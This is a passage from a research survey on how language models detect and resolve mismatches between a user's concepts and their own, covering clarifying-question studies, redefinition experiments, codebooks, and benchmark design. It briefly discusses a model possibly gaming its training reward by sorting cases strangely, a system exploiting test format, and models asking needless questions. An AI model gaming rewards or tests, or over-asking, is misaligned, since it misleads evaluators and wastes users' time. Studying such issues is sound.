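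All nine untrained models in the study did better when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements. This is probably because a model can write a question by guessing where people might differ, but has to work out what each person thinks to list their disagreements.

Giving a model the participants' private goals and assumptions made an even larger difference. With them, the untrained Qwen3-8B did far better than GPT-5.4 did without them. GPT-5.4 had invented these goals and assumptions together with the disagreements, so they are close to an answer key. The result still suggests that the models can write good questions once they know what each person thinks, and that the hard part is inferring this from the conversation.

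The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.4 wrote questions for 300 of the training conversations, and Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the ones that had revealed a real difference. The second stage used group relative policy optimisation, the method used in most training for ordinary clarifying questions. Qwen3-8B wrote five sets of questions for each of the 1,200 conversations, and the reward for each set was its F1 score. Extra questions that revealed no difference would lower the F1 score, so the model couldn't raise its reward just by asking more.

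Both stages were necessary. Imitation alone reached an F1 of at most 38.1, and reinforcement learning alone reached 31.3. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but the trained model is much smaller. Almost half of its questions still failed, most often because both participants chose the same option.

### Real meetings

The researchers also tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. Three models each wrote a set of questions from each meeting's transcript, and the participants answered them separately without knowing which model had written which set. They then saw where their answers differed and marked whether each difference was a genuine disagreement that the meeting hadn't resolved. The trained model found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained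 Qwen3-8B. Of the 43 participants, 27 voted the trained model's questions the best.

The 2.89 includes every difference that at least one participant confirmed. The figure falls to 1.89 if a majority must confirm each difference and to 1.22 if everyone must. Liu and colleagues prefer the looser rule because a difference may be apparent only to the person with the unusual interpretation. However, people who have just learned that a colleague chose another answer may be inclined to call the difference a real disagreement. The researchers also didn't follow the projects to see whether any of these differences would have caused trouble.

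### How many of these differences concern meaning?

Only 24.2% of the planted disagreements in the test set were about what a term meant. That share mostly reflects the design, since conversations typically had about four planted disagreements and at least one had to involve a term. In the real meetings, the share was 18.1%.

The share of concept mismatches may be higher. Another 31.9% of the disagreements in the real meetings involved different standards for judging whether a goal had been met, and 16.4% involved different boundaries for a task. If two colleagues agree to stop when the software is "stable" but have different standards for stability, they have a concept mismatch, because they will disagree about whether some versions are stable. Other disagreements, such as those about which tools to use, are not concept mismatches.

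Training helped less with terms than with most other kinds of disagreement. The trained model found 49.1% of the planted disagreements about terms, up from 25.8% before training but below GPT-5.4's 61.5%. GPT-5.4 asked more questions per conversation (an average of 5.8, compared with 4.5), which may explain part of the gap. The trained model found a larger share of the disagreements about standards (65.4%) and about the boundaries of a task (56.4%).

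The researchers also tested whether it is enough for a model to ask about ambiguous words. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 49.5 when it could ask about anything, but only 2.2 when it asked about the phrases with the most dictionary senses. When it had to choose the four most ambiguous expressions itself, it scored 9.7. The same restriction lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score much less, from 43.0 to 39.9.

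The two models picked out the disputed expressions about equally often, but GPT-5.4 tended to write answer options in which a single option covered both participants' meanings. A list of ambiguous words may therefore be a reasonable starting point, if the model then works out how these particular people might understand them.

### When the model is one of the parties

In these studies, the model that writes the questions is a third party, whereas a model talking with a user is also one of the two parties who may differ. In the experiment closest to this case, *Illusion of Alignment* used models in place of both parties. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents discussed a problem, answered the trained model's questions separately, and discussed the problem again if their answers differed. Their success rate rose from 24.6% to 35.4% on 65 group problems and from 21.6% to 25.0% on 148 programming tasks. Asking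 the agents to look for hidden disagreements themselves barely changed the results. But the agents in the group problems start with different facts, so the gain on those problems doesn't show that the questions uncovered different concepts.

Nobody seems to have tested the method on a user and a model. The following is a proposal for how it could work, using the manager who asks for a list of inactive customers:

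1. The model writes its query and runs it, but doesn't act on the result.
2. It selects a few accounts that other reasonable definitions of "inactive" might sort differently.
3. The manager says whether each one belongs on the list, without seeing how the query sorted it.
4. The model compares the answers with the query's results. If they differ, it shows the manager the account and asks what made the difference.

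| Account | Last order | Status | Model's query | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three years ago | Closed | Inactive | Inactive |
| B | Last month | Suspended | Inactive | Not inactive |
| C | 14 months ago | Active | Not inactive | Inactive |
| D | Last week | Active | Not inactive | Not inactive |

Only accounts B and C expose the mismatch. The model can easily sort all 1,000 accounts, but the manager has time for only a few, so the choice of cases matters. If the model and the manager differ on 12% of accounts, the chance that five random accounts include at least one they disagree on is 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. Reaching 90% would take about 18 accounts.

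Knowing what the list is for can narrow the search. If the model is about to delete the accounts, the serious mistakes are all among the 180 it has selected, 30 of which belong to customers who still buy. A random sample of five from the 180 would include at least one of those customers about 60% of the time.

The proposal is most likely to fail at choosing cases. A model that has never considered the date of the last order has no reason to pick account B over any other account it has marked inactive. The trained model similarly missed a difference in a test conversation about an "internal pilot" of an investment strategy. One participant meant simulated trades and the other meant real money, but nothing in the conversation suggested the distinction. A second model might not think of the missing definition either, since models tend to favour the same usual meanings.

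One remedy is to choose cases by their data instead of by possible definitions. Among the accounts marked "active", the model could pick those that differ most in the other columns, such as order date, total spending and region. An account with no orders for 14 months would probably turn up even if the model had never thought of defining "inactive" that way. This is harder with posters, which have no table of properties.

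The model's answers for the comparison have to be taken from the query itself, because what the model says about a single account may not match the rule it uses in its work. The manager's answers can also mislead. In the study by Marti and colleagues, people repeated their own answers 88% of the time, as would be expected if about 6% of answers were slips. At that rate, a manager who agreed with the model completely would still seem to differ on at least one of five accounts about 28% of the time. A manager might also leave out account B because suspended customers can't use a coupon, not because the manager considers them active. A different answer therefore justifies a follow-up question, but not a change to the rule.

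Training a model to find differences between its own concept and a user's could also reward it for sorting cases strangely, because the model would supply one of the two answers being compared. The meeting experiments avoided this problem because the model that wrote the questions had no control over the participants' answers. Developers could prevent the problem in training by taking the model's answers from a frozen copy that does the task without knowing which cases will be compared.

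The training data would also have to change. GPT-5.4 generated both sides of every disagreement in IoA-Suite, so the model being trained never has to check its own use of a word. Developers could instead have that model and a group of people sort the same cases, then build the training conversations around the words they apply differently.

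## Does the user's answer change how the model uses the word?

Asking a question helps only if the model then uses the word the way the user does. Suppose the shop manager says account B isn't inactive, because that customer ordered last month. The model could take B off the list and leave the other 29 recent buyers on it. Or it could switch to a rule based on the date of the last order, which would remove all 30 and, with the right cut-off, add the 90 lapsed customers its first query missed. B comes off the list either way, so the manager can't tell from B alone whether the model has changed its rule.

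A user can convey a word's meaning by defining it, by settling on a shared name during a conversation, or by acting in ways that let the model infer it. Short, explicit definitions have produced the best results so far.

### Does a stated definition last?

GPT-6-astra used a new meaning 99.8% of the time when a short prompt stated it. In a longer conversation, the user may then use the same words in other ways. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested the effect of a single later sentence on Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. They told the model to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", then measured which word it would use to complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". They did this for all 870 ordered pairs from a list of 30 common words.

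The instruction worked when the gap came right after it. Across all the pairs, the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0% to 59%, and the usual word's fell from 18% to 2%. The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the gap, without explaining why.

| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
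| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakens it |

Without an instruction, the same sentences barely changed the model's choices. The last row, where the redefined word appears in its old sense, is closest to ordinary use. A manager who has defined "inactive" by order date might later mention "the inactive accounts that support closed in May". A model that behaved like this one would then give the definition less weight.

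The test has some weaknesses. In both reversals, the model moved towards the word that had just appeared in the inserted sentence, so it may partly have been repeating that word. The instruction was also about how to read a word, but the test measured which word the model would write. A person who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse".

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested nine models on translation from Mandarin to English. They gave 150 familiar nouns new meanings, so that the word for "programmer" might now mean "apple", and counted how often the translations used the new meaning. The models used it 75% of the time overall, 86% when the sentence suited the new meaning (for example, by mentioning ripeness), and 64% when it suited the old one. In a second experiment, where both meanings fitted the sentence, they used the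 new meaning 80% of the time.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The table shows how often the translation used the new meaning in the first experiment.

| How the prompt presents the new meaning | Nine models, no reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As a rule to ignore | 60% | 0% |
| As a rule in a language game | 72% | About 99.7% |
| As usage in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% | About 99.7% |
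| As a plain dictionary entry | 82% | About 99.7% |
| As a rule to follow even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% | About 99.7% |

Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when the prompt told them to ignore it. GPT-5.5 did so 29% of the time without reasoning and never with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two Qwen3 models, which then used the new meaning in nearly every translation, whatever the prompt told them. So a model that usually uses the new meaning when told to may just be copying whatever meaning it finds in the prompt. Such a model could delete the wrong accounts if a manager defined "inactive" one way for a coupon and then asked it to forget that definition before deleting inactive accounts.

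When Wu and colleagues replaced "means" with "may mean" in the definitions, use of the new meaning fell from 75% to 57%, with the largest drop in sentences that suited the old meaning. Giving a tentative definition less weight is reasonable when it comes from a dictionary entry that might be wrong, but people also hedge when they explain what they mean themselves. Repeating the definition five times in a row didn't help. Putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised the rate to 87%, which suggests that an assistant should restate the user's definition just before it starts work. All the models except GPT-5.5, though, were open models from 2025 or earlier.

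### Definitions with exceptions

Most real definitions draw a boundary around a familiar concept, often with exceptions, rather than swap one noun for another. Political scientists write such definitions in codebooks, which give annotators rules for classifying news reports and other texts. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks: ACE, from a programme on extracting information from text; ACLED, a dataset on violence and protest; CAMEO, a scheme for classifying political events; and the codebook of the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which covers the United States.

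| Is it a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a sign | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Protesters turn violent | Yes | No | Yes, as a riot | Yes |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No | Yes, as its own subclass | Left out for lack of resources |

The same report of young people smashing shop windows would therefore get different labels. Each definition suits a different purpose, so none of them is wrong.

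Human annotators help expose gaps in a codebook because they ask questions such as whether labour strikes count as protests. A model can label every article plausibly without raising the question, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure. They showed in a simulation that a more accurate model doesn't solve the problem. In the simulated data, peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it, and the aim was to measure the effect of peaceful protests. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimate was wrong however accurately the model applied it. A standard correction based on 1,000 expert labels didn't help, because the experts had worked from the same incomplete codebook.

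Researchers who use language models often let the model decide what a concept covers. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed eight leading journals from 2022 to late 2025 and found 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers did not try to define the concept. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was offensive without explaining what counts as offensive. Only four tasks had a prompt that defined in detail what to include and exclude. Ordinary users probably write such definitions even less often.

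A detailed definition doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) tested small open models on three codebooks, including one for political violence in Pakistan. That codebook defines "riot" narrowly, excluding most clashes with the police. A fight between students and police would count as a "violent political demonstration". Given the full 12-category codebook, Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.53.

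Removing parts of the codebook generally lowered the score, but once the researchers had removed the clarifications and examples, Mistral did better with the category names alone than with the names and their definitions. Desai and colleagues cite this study as evidence that detailed definitions can sometimes reduce performance. But the result comes from one model and one dataset, the definitions were mostly single sentences, and the full codebook still gave the best score.

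Other tests suggest that the models relied heavily on what the category names usually mean. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both did worse when the researchers swapped the names, so that "riot" might appear above the definition of an assassination, or used uninformative names such as "LABEL_1". When using a codebook for party manifestos, Mistral put a passage about education funding under welfare, although the definition of that category explicitly excluded education.

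Training helped much more than rewriting the instructions. A clearer format for the Pakistan codebook raised Mistral's F1 from 0.44 to 0.53, and training on human-labelled examples then raised it to 0.82. The training set had about 21,000 examples, but most of the improvement came from the first tenth. An organisation with a stable definition might be able to supply 2,000 examples, but a manager who wants one list could not.

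These weak results are compatible with models following simple redefinitions almost perfectly. The models tested on codebooks were small and came out in 2023 or 2024, so current models would probably do better. Codebook tasks are also harder, because a codebook contains many definitions whose exceptions refer to each other, under names that already have a usual meaning. A redefinition item gives one short meaning, and the right answer follows directly from it. The contract questions described earlier fall in between, and adding the definition to those helped GPT-5.6-terra only modestly. A twelve-month rule for inactive customers is closer to the simple items, while a full account of "appealing for a five-year-old" would be more like a codebook.

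### Agreeing on names in conversation

People often reach a shared meaning without defining anything. Two people who keep discussing the same odd shape may begin by describing it at length as a smiling dog with its tail in the air and end up calling it "happy dog". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement a conceptual pact. It applies only to those two people, and they can change it if it stops being useful.

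A pact can affect how partners describe things other than the one they named. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had the people in 151 pairs each describe 20 abstract shapes alone, play a naming game with their partner using ten other shapes, and then describe the first 20 again. The partners' descriptions of the shapes they had never discussed became more alike. People were also more likely to reuse a name from the game for a shape that closely resembled the one it had named.

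A user who explains "inactive" with a few example accounts hopes for the same effect, since the examples should also show the model how to classify the other accounts. But the change was small, about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. It also wasn't clearly larger for shapes resembling those the pair had discussed repeatedly, so part of it may have come from the pair getting used to the task or to each other's style.

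People and models seem to find it harder to form pacts with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used a game with ten tangrams, vaguely human figures made of simple geometric pieces. One partner described a figure, the other tried to pick it out, and both learned whether the choice was right. They swapped roles each round, and each figure came up five times.

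| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 |

Pairs of people mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while pairs of GPT-5 copies relied on geometry and used a comparison alone only 5% of the time. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt. Most partners reused more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this when it described figures to a copy of itself, but showed no clear sign of doing so with a person.

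The researchers then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short, and shorten them further as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as people's, and accuracy in mixed pairs rose slightly. But mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs and shared less of their wording. Two copies of GPT-5 did very well with the same prompt, so the short style wasn't the obstacle. Of the people who played with this version, 59% thought their partner was human, so a partner that sounds human doesn't necessarily mean the same things by its words as a person does.

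Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar starting interpretations before they can build a pact, which two copies of one model would have. A simpler explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that GPT-5, a model from 2025, has trouble seeing an ice skater in a few triangles. That would matter much less in a conversation about customer accounts. Either way, the gap between 99% and 70% is a warning for developers who train with simulated users, because a model that coordinates almost perfectly with a copy of itself may do much worse with people.

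Models can also succeed together without adapting to each other. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people in a similar game. The agents identified the right shape in 95% of rounds. To test whether their shared wording depended on their history together, the researchers took rounds about the same shape from two different pairs and compared the wording as if the speakers had been partners.

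People shared far fewer terms with these artificial partners than with their real ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared term with either kind of partner. Its descriptions were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two of them would share a term, and this measure could hardly have detected a pact. The rise from 56% to 99% in the other study suggests that copies of GPT-5 do learn something from playing together. Still, a model can repeat a user's words without adopting the user's meaning.

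Training may help models form pacts. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding models for both success and short messages led them to develop names that human listeners could follow. The model was always the speaker, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to adopt a person's name for something.

### Inferring a concept from what someone does

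Users also reveal their concepts by what they choose, correct and ignore. An observer who overlooks those concepts can draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the preferences behind it. The usual method assumes that the person sees the situation as the observer does:

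P(preferences | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences) × P(preferences)

The alternative is to infer the person's preferences and concepts together:

P(preferences, concepts | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | preferences, concepts) × P(preferences, concepts)

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is sometimes in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice may think of every building as an obstacle.

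Suppose an observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first two, the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. On the third, an ordinary street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. Assume that on each trip she has a 95% chance of choosing the place that fits her preference and her idea of which routes are open.

| Alice prefers | Knows she can walk through? | Probability of these three trips |
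|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8574 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0451 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the unlocked buildings considers only the two "yes" rows and puts the probability that she prefers fast food at 0.0451 / (0.0024 + 0.0451), or about 95%. From the same three trips, an observer who starts with all four rows equally likely puts the probability that she prefers the bakery at (0.0024 + 0.8574) / 0.95, or about 90%.

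The researchers got the same pattern in simulated mazes. The method that ignored concepts was confidently wrong when the simulated walker overlooked the shortcuts, while the joint method was right. They also used a result from Viano and colleagues (2021) to put an upper limit on how much performance an observer can lose by ignoring the person's concepts:

loss ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, D is the largest difference between how the world works and how the person thinks it works, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The multiplier on R × D is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small conceptual difference can therefore matter a great deal in a long task, though this is a worst case and not an estimate.

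In a test with 100 people, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference in the hardest case, and at least 98% did so in the others. The instructions told them that some walkers might overlook the shortcuts, so the test shows that people can take this into account when told about it, but not that they would think of it themselves. The joint method had the same help, because the researchers built in the shortcuts as the one thing a walker might miss.

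The method could help a model learn from a user's corrections. Suppose the manager keeps taking suspended customers off lists of inactive customers if they ordered recently. A model that assumes "inactive" refers to account status might conclude that the manager wants to give those customers special treatment. If it also considers that the manager may use the word differently, it has a simpler explanation. A helpful observer would tell Alice that the doors are open because she is mistaken about the buildings, but the manager isn't mistaken, so the model should adopt the manager's rule.

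Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one. The child and an adult may both want equal shares and still disagree about what is fair. The calculation about Alice, however, estimates her concepts and preferences together, using her trip to the bakery as evidence about both. This supports considering people's concepts while learning what they value, rather than settling the concepts first.

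### Repairing the difference

A user who notices a mismatch doesn't have to wait for the model to infer it. Subramonyam and colleagues list some "alignment moves", their term for ways collaborators can repair a mismatch. The table gives five of these moves. The poster examples are adapted from the paper, and the customer list examples are new.

| Move | Poster | Customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Point to museum posters that are playful but clear | "Account C belongs on the list" |
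| Counterexample | Rule out anything like a Halloween poster | "Account B doesn't" |
| Contrast | Compare two weights of lettering | Compare a list based on status with one based on order dates |
| Reframing | Treat it as a museum display, not a birthday invitation | "I want people who have stopped buying, not people who can't log in" |
| Setting priorities | Put readability before novelty | "Missing a lapsed customer is worse than including a current one" |

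The best way to give feedback depends on how precisely the user can identify the problem. Someone who knows only that the poster feels wrong can choose between two versions, while someone who knows that it has too much text can ask for less. Examples are easy to give but don't show the reason behind them. The manager's remark about account B fits a rule about order dates, a rule that exempts suspended customers, or an exception for one person. Reframing can correct several things at once, but it can also change parts that were already right.

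The paper describes how a teacher could correct an AI system that writes quiz questions about unimportant details. The system first shows its criteria for importance, such as how often a name appears or where a sentence comes in the text. The teacher removes those criteria and asks the system to imagine what a student would need to know to apply energy transfer to a new problem. The system might then suggest causal explanations as a criterion, and the teacher could give them more weight. This helps only if the system's stated criteria are the ones that shape its questions. The model would also usually receive the teacher's changes as additional prompt text, so tentative wording or a later conflicting example could weaken them, as with any other definition.

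Subramonyam and colleagues offer the moves as a guide to designing interfaces and have not tested them as a training target. One way to test them would be to reward a model for how well it sorts cases that the user hasn't mentioned. After the manager's correction, the model would be rewarded for removing the other 29 recent buyers, but not for removing only account B. A model that removed every suspended account would lose some of that reward, because some of those customers stopped ordering years ago.

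## How should the skill be tested?

Three recent tests focus on the questions a model asks. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model keeps asking when users give poor answers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague for information they need to complete a task. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) introduces VagueBench, in which a simulated user reveals the hidden parts of a request only when the model asks about them. The table compares these with six other tests.

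| Test | Hidden from the model | Can it ask? | Who plays the user | Step measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Xiao's missing-definition questions | A term's definition | No | Nobody | Using a definition; noticing only indirectly |
| Jung and Gonen's PHANTOMBENCH | Nothing, as the concept doesn't exist | Yes, but gets no reply | Nobody | Noticing |
| Shaikh and colleagues' RIFTS | Context that a real user left out | Yes, but gets no reply | Nobody | Deciding |
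| Zhao and colleagues' AskBench | Details of an exam question | Yes | A judge model | Asking, using the answer |
| Tao and colleagues' DiscoBench | Details that separate similar things | Yes | A model with prepared clues | Noticing, asking, using the answer |
| Liu and colleagues' IoA-Suite | Two speakers' private goals and assumptions | Yes, with multiple-choice questions | A model for each speaker | Noticing |
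| Luo and colleagues' ClarifyMT-Bench | Details of a request | Yes | Replies that models wrote in advance | Deciding |
| *HiL-Bench* | Information that the task requires | Yes | A model that matches questions to prepared answers | Asking |
| VagueBench | Parts of the user's intent | Yes | A model with rules about what to reveal | Asking |

None of these tests defines the user's concept in advance with labelled cases. In much of the older work that Tanjim and colleagues survey, a system labels each question as ambiguous or clear, which measures only whether the system notices ambiguity.

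The tests also differ in whether they include requests that need no clarifying question. RIFTS includes them, which makes it easy to spot models that almost never ask. The models in that study handled 96% of those requests correctly, but only 2% of the others. Every AskBench request has something missing or wrong, so the test can detect needless questions only after the model has everything it needs.

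### Users who answer badly

ClarifyMT-Bench starts with 1,020 requests, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. Language models wrote about 95% of them, and two annotators removed faulty ones. The kinds include words with two meanings ("Please tell me about the seal"), unclear goals ("Help me write a report") and value words for which the request gives no standard ("Recommend a good movie"). This last kind is the closest to concept mismatch.

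Each request leads to six conversations, one for each type of user, for a total of 6,120. For example, a user asks for a three-day trip plan, and the assistant asks about the destination, dates and budget. The table shows how each type of user replies and how often two models then responded correctly.

| User | Reply | Right move | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, March 12 to 14, about $800, temples | Answer | 37% | 97% |
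| Vague | Somewhere in Japan in early spring | Ask again | 95% | 37% |
| Off-topic | Is Japan safe at the moment? | Ask again | 96% | 60% |
| Contradictory | Keep it cheap, or rather, make it fancy | Ask again | 92% | 42% |
| Factually wrong | Kyoto, near the Eiffel Tower | Ask again | 94% | 39% |
| Refusing | Anything is fine, just make the plan | Answer | 36% | 73% |

Claude usually asked again, even when the user had supplied every detail, while Qwen usually answered. Asking again is right for four of the six users, so a model that always asked again would average 67%. That beats two of the ten models in the study and is only ten points below the best, Llama 3.1 70B.

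Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. However, eight of the ten models did worse with the precise user than with the vague one, so after the first reply those eight were more likely to ask a needless question than to answer too soon. Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as conversations get longer, but much of this drop may come from the scoring. Every model's second-turn score is within one percentage point of the product of its first-turn score and its average across the six users. We would expect this if the second turn counted as correct only when the first was correct too.

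The conversations are also scripted. The model sees the exchange up to a certain point and chooses its next move, but the user's reply answers a question that another model wrote. The test therefore measures whether a model decides to ask, but not whether its own question would get a useful answer. GPT-4.1 rates the questions separately, and its ratings correlate with people's at 0.66.

With the vague user, a model gets credit only for asking, so it gets none if it drafts a spring itinerary for Japan and states its assumptions. The six users differ in how well they answer, but none of them uses an ordinary word in an unusual sense.

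### Four versions of each item

To test for concept mismatch, researchers need users whose concepts they know. The simplest way to pin down a concept is with labelled cases. In the customer example, the manager would label each account in a sample as inactive or not. The researchers would then have the model do the task without hints and compare its list with the manager's labels. They would have to repeat this for each model they test.

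The following design is a proposal. It uses four versions of each item:

| Version | What the manager means | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | Goes by account status, as the model does | Act |
| Difference that matters | Goes by order dates, and the model's list includes recent buyers | Ask |
| Difference that doesn't matter | Goes by order dates, but both rules select the same accounts this month | Act |
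| Missing concept | Wants the "squirrels", the staff's name for customers who save coupons for one big order | Ask for a definition or examples |

A model that always asks gets the first and third versions wrong, and one that never asks gets the second and fourth wrong. The third version also catches a model that has learned people use "inactive" differently and asks whenever it sees the word, without checking whether the answer would change the list. The missing concept needs its own version because an unfamiliar term is easier to notice than an unfamiliar use of a familiar one. A single score for both could hide that a model notices only unfamiliar terms.

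The request "List the inactive customers" is identical in the first three versions, so no model could distinguish them by wording alone. Each item needs some other evidence, such as last month's approved list. In the first version, that list follows account status. In the second and third, it leaves out two suspended customers who had just placed orders. This omission should make the model doubt that the manager goes by account status, but it doesn't settle which rule the manager uses, who may just exempt suspended customers. In the third version, the model can try both rules on this month's table and see that they give the same result.

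When a model fails an item, the researchers can rerun it several times, doing one more step for the model each time. First they tell it that the manager may use the word differently, then that it should ask a question, and finally what the manager's answer is. The first hint that fixes the result shows which step the model couldn't do. If the model still fails after being told the manager's answer, it has failed to use that answer.

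### Scoring 200 items

Suppose the test has 200 items, 50 of each version, so 100 need a question. As in the earlier example, a question takes one minute and a wrong reading wastes 30 minutes.

Models A and B each ask a question on 80 of the items that need one and 20 of those that don't. Model A usually asks about a specific case, such as a suspended customer who ordered last month. Model B asks "What do you mean by that?" This works for most missing concepts, but a manager asked this about "inactive" may only say "customers who aren't active any more". The table also includes a model that never asks and one that asks Model B's question every time. For simplicity, that question is assumed to always work for missing concepts and never for mismatches.

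| | Never asks | Always asks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of asking | None asked | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Recall of asking | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over-asking, out of 100 items that need no question | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Needed questions that target the real difference | None asked | 50 of 100 | 72 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
| Task loss, in minutes | 3,000 | 1,700 | 940 | 1,780 |

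Model A leaves 28 differences unresolved, so its loss is 28 × 30 minutes plus 100 minutes for its questions, or 940 minutes. Model B has the same F1 but leaves 56 unresolved, so its loss is 1,780 minutes, almost twice as much. That is slightly more than the loss of the model that always asks.

Always asking does so well here because half of the items need a question, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only four requests in 100 needed one, two because of a mismatch and two because of a missing concept, and the models behaved as they did in the test, the loss per 100 requests would be 160 minutes for always asking, 120 for never asking, 90 for Model B and 56 for Model A. A test should report results for each version separately so that readers can weight them by how often each situation occurs in their own work.

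*HiL-Bench* uses a better measure than ordinary F1, called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the model's questions that target a missing piece of information, and recall is the share of those missing pieces that the model asks about. Model A would score 0.72 and Model B 0.44. However, missing a question about coupons lowers Ask-F1 as much as missing one about deleting accounts, so it can't replace task loss.

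The loss should be calculated from the finished list and, like the training reward proposed earlier, include accounts that never came up in the conversation. Small differences in scores mean little with 200 items. A recall of 80% on 100 items, for example, has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

### What can make a score misleading

A simulated user who volunteers information makes vague questions seem more effective than they are. Deng and colleagues noticed this problem and made their simulated user stricter for training, but they tested with a cooperative one, so vague questions could still have drawn out information during testing. VagueBench's simulated user reveals an item only if a question matches it, and deflects other questions without giving clues. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of how well agents learn a user's preferences, restricts its simulated user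 for the same reason.

Researchers can check for such leaks. When M R and colleagues examined 667 answers that their simulated user gave to one trained model, almost every hidden detail followed from a question, but the model had asked specifically for only 18% of these details. For another 81%, it had only named the topic, for example by asking about the sofa rather than its colour. In a test of concept mismatch, a simulated user this helpful might answer a general question about the customer list by stating the manager's whole rule.

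A simulated user may also share the tested model's concepts. A language model told to define "inactive" by order dates might revert to account status when asked about a suspended customer, and the mismatch would disappear. This risk is realistic, since *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that prompt-based simulators struggle to stick to their assigned goals and profiles. With labelled cases, a program can look up the answer to "Is this account inactive?", so no language model has to judge it.

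Labels from people also avoid the faults of model-written answer keys. A researcher checked part of the missing-definition test and found that many of the model-written keys in that part were faulty. In a mismatch test, a model that writes the key may also record its own meaning of the word as the right one. Comparing participants' own answers, as Liu and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

The main score should come from a prompt that doesn't warn the model that something may be unclear, because a model in ordinary use gets no such warning. ClarifyMT-Bench gives one by telling the model to decide between answering and asking, and to begin its reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". In DiscoBench, a similar warning nearly doubled the number of questions asked.

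Models can also learn the format of a test. Luo and colleagues built a system, ClarifyAgent, that raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 71% to 88%. One of its steps guesses which of the six types of user is present. Since the type determines the right move, part of the improvement may come from knowledge of how the researchers built the test. Test builders can make the format harder to learn by mixing the items with ordinary work, varying the tasks and keeping some words and users private. Jung and Gonen's method of generating new terms could supply names for missing concepts, but someone would still have to define each name.

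### How simulated users compare with real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps airline and shop customers. The agent and the 165 tasks were the same for both groups. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

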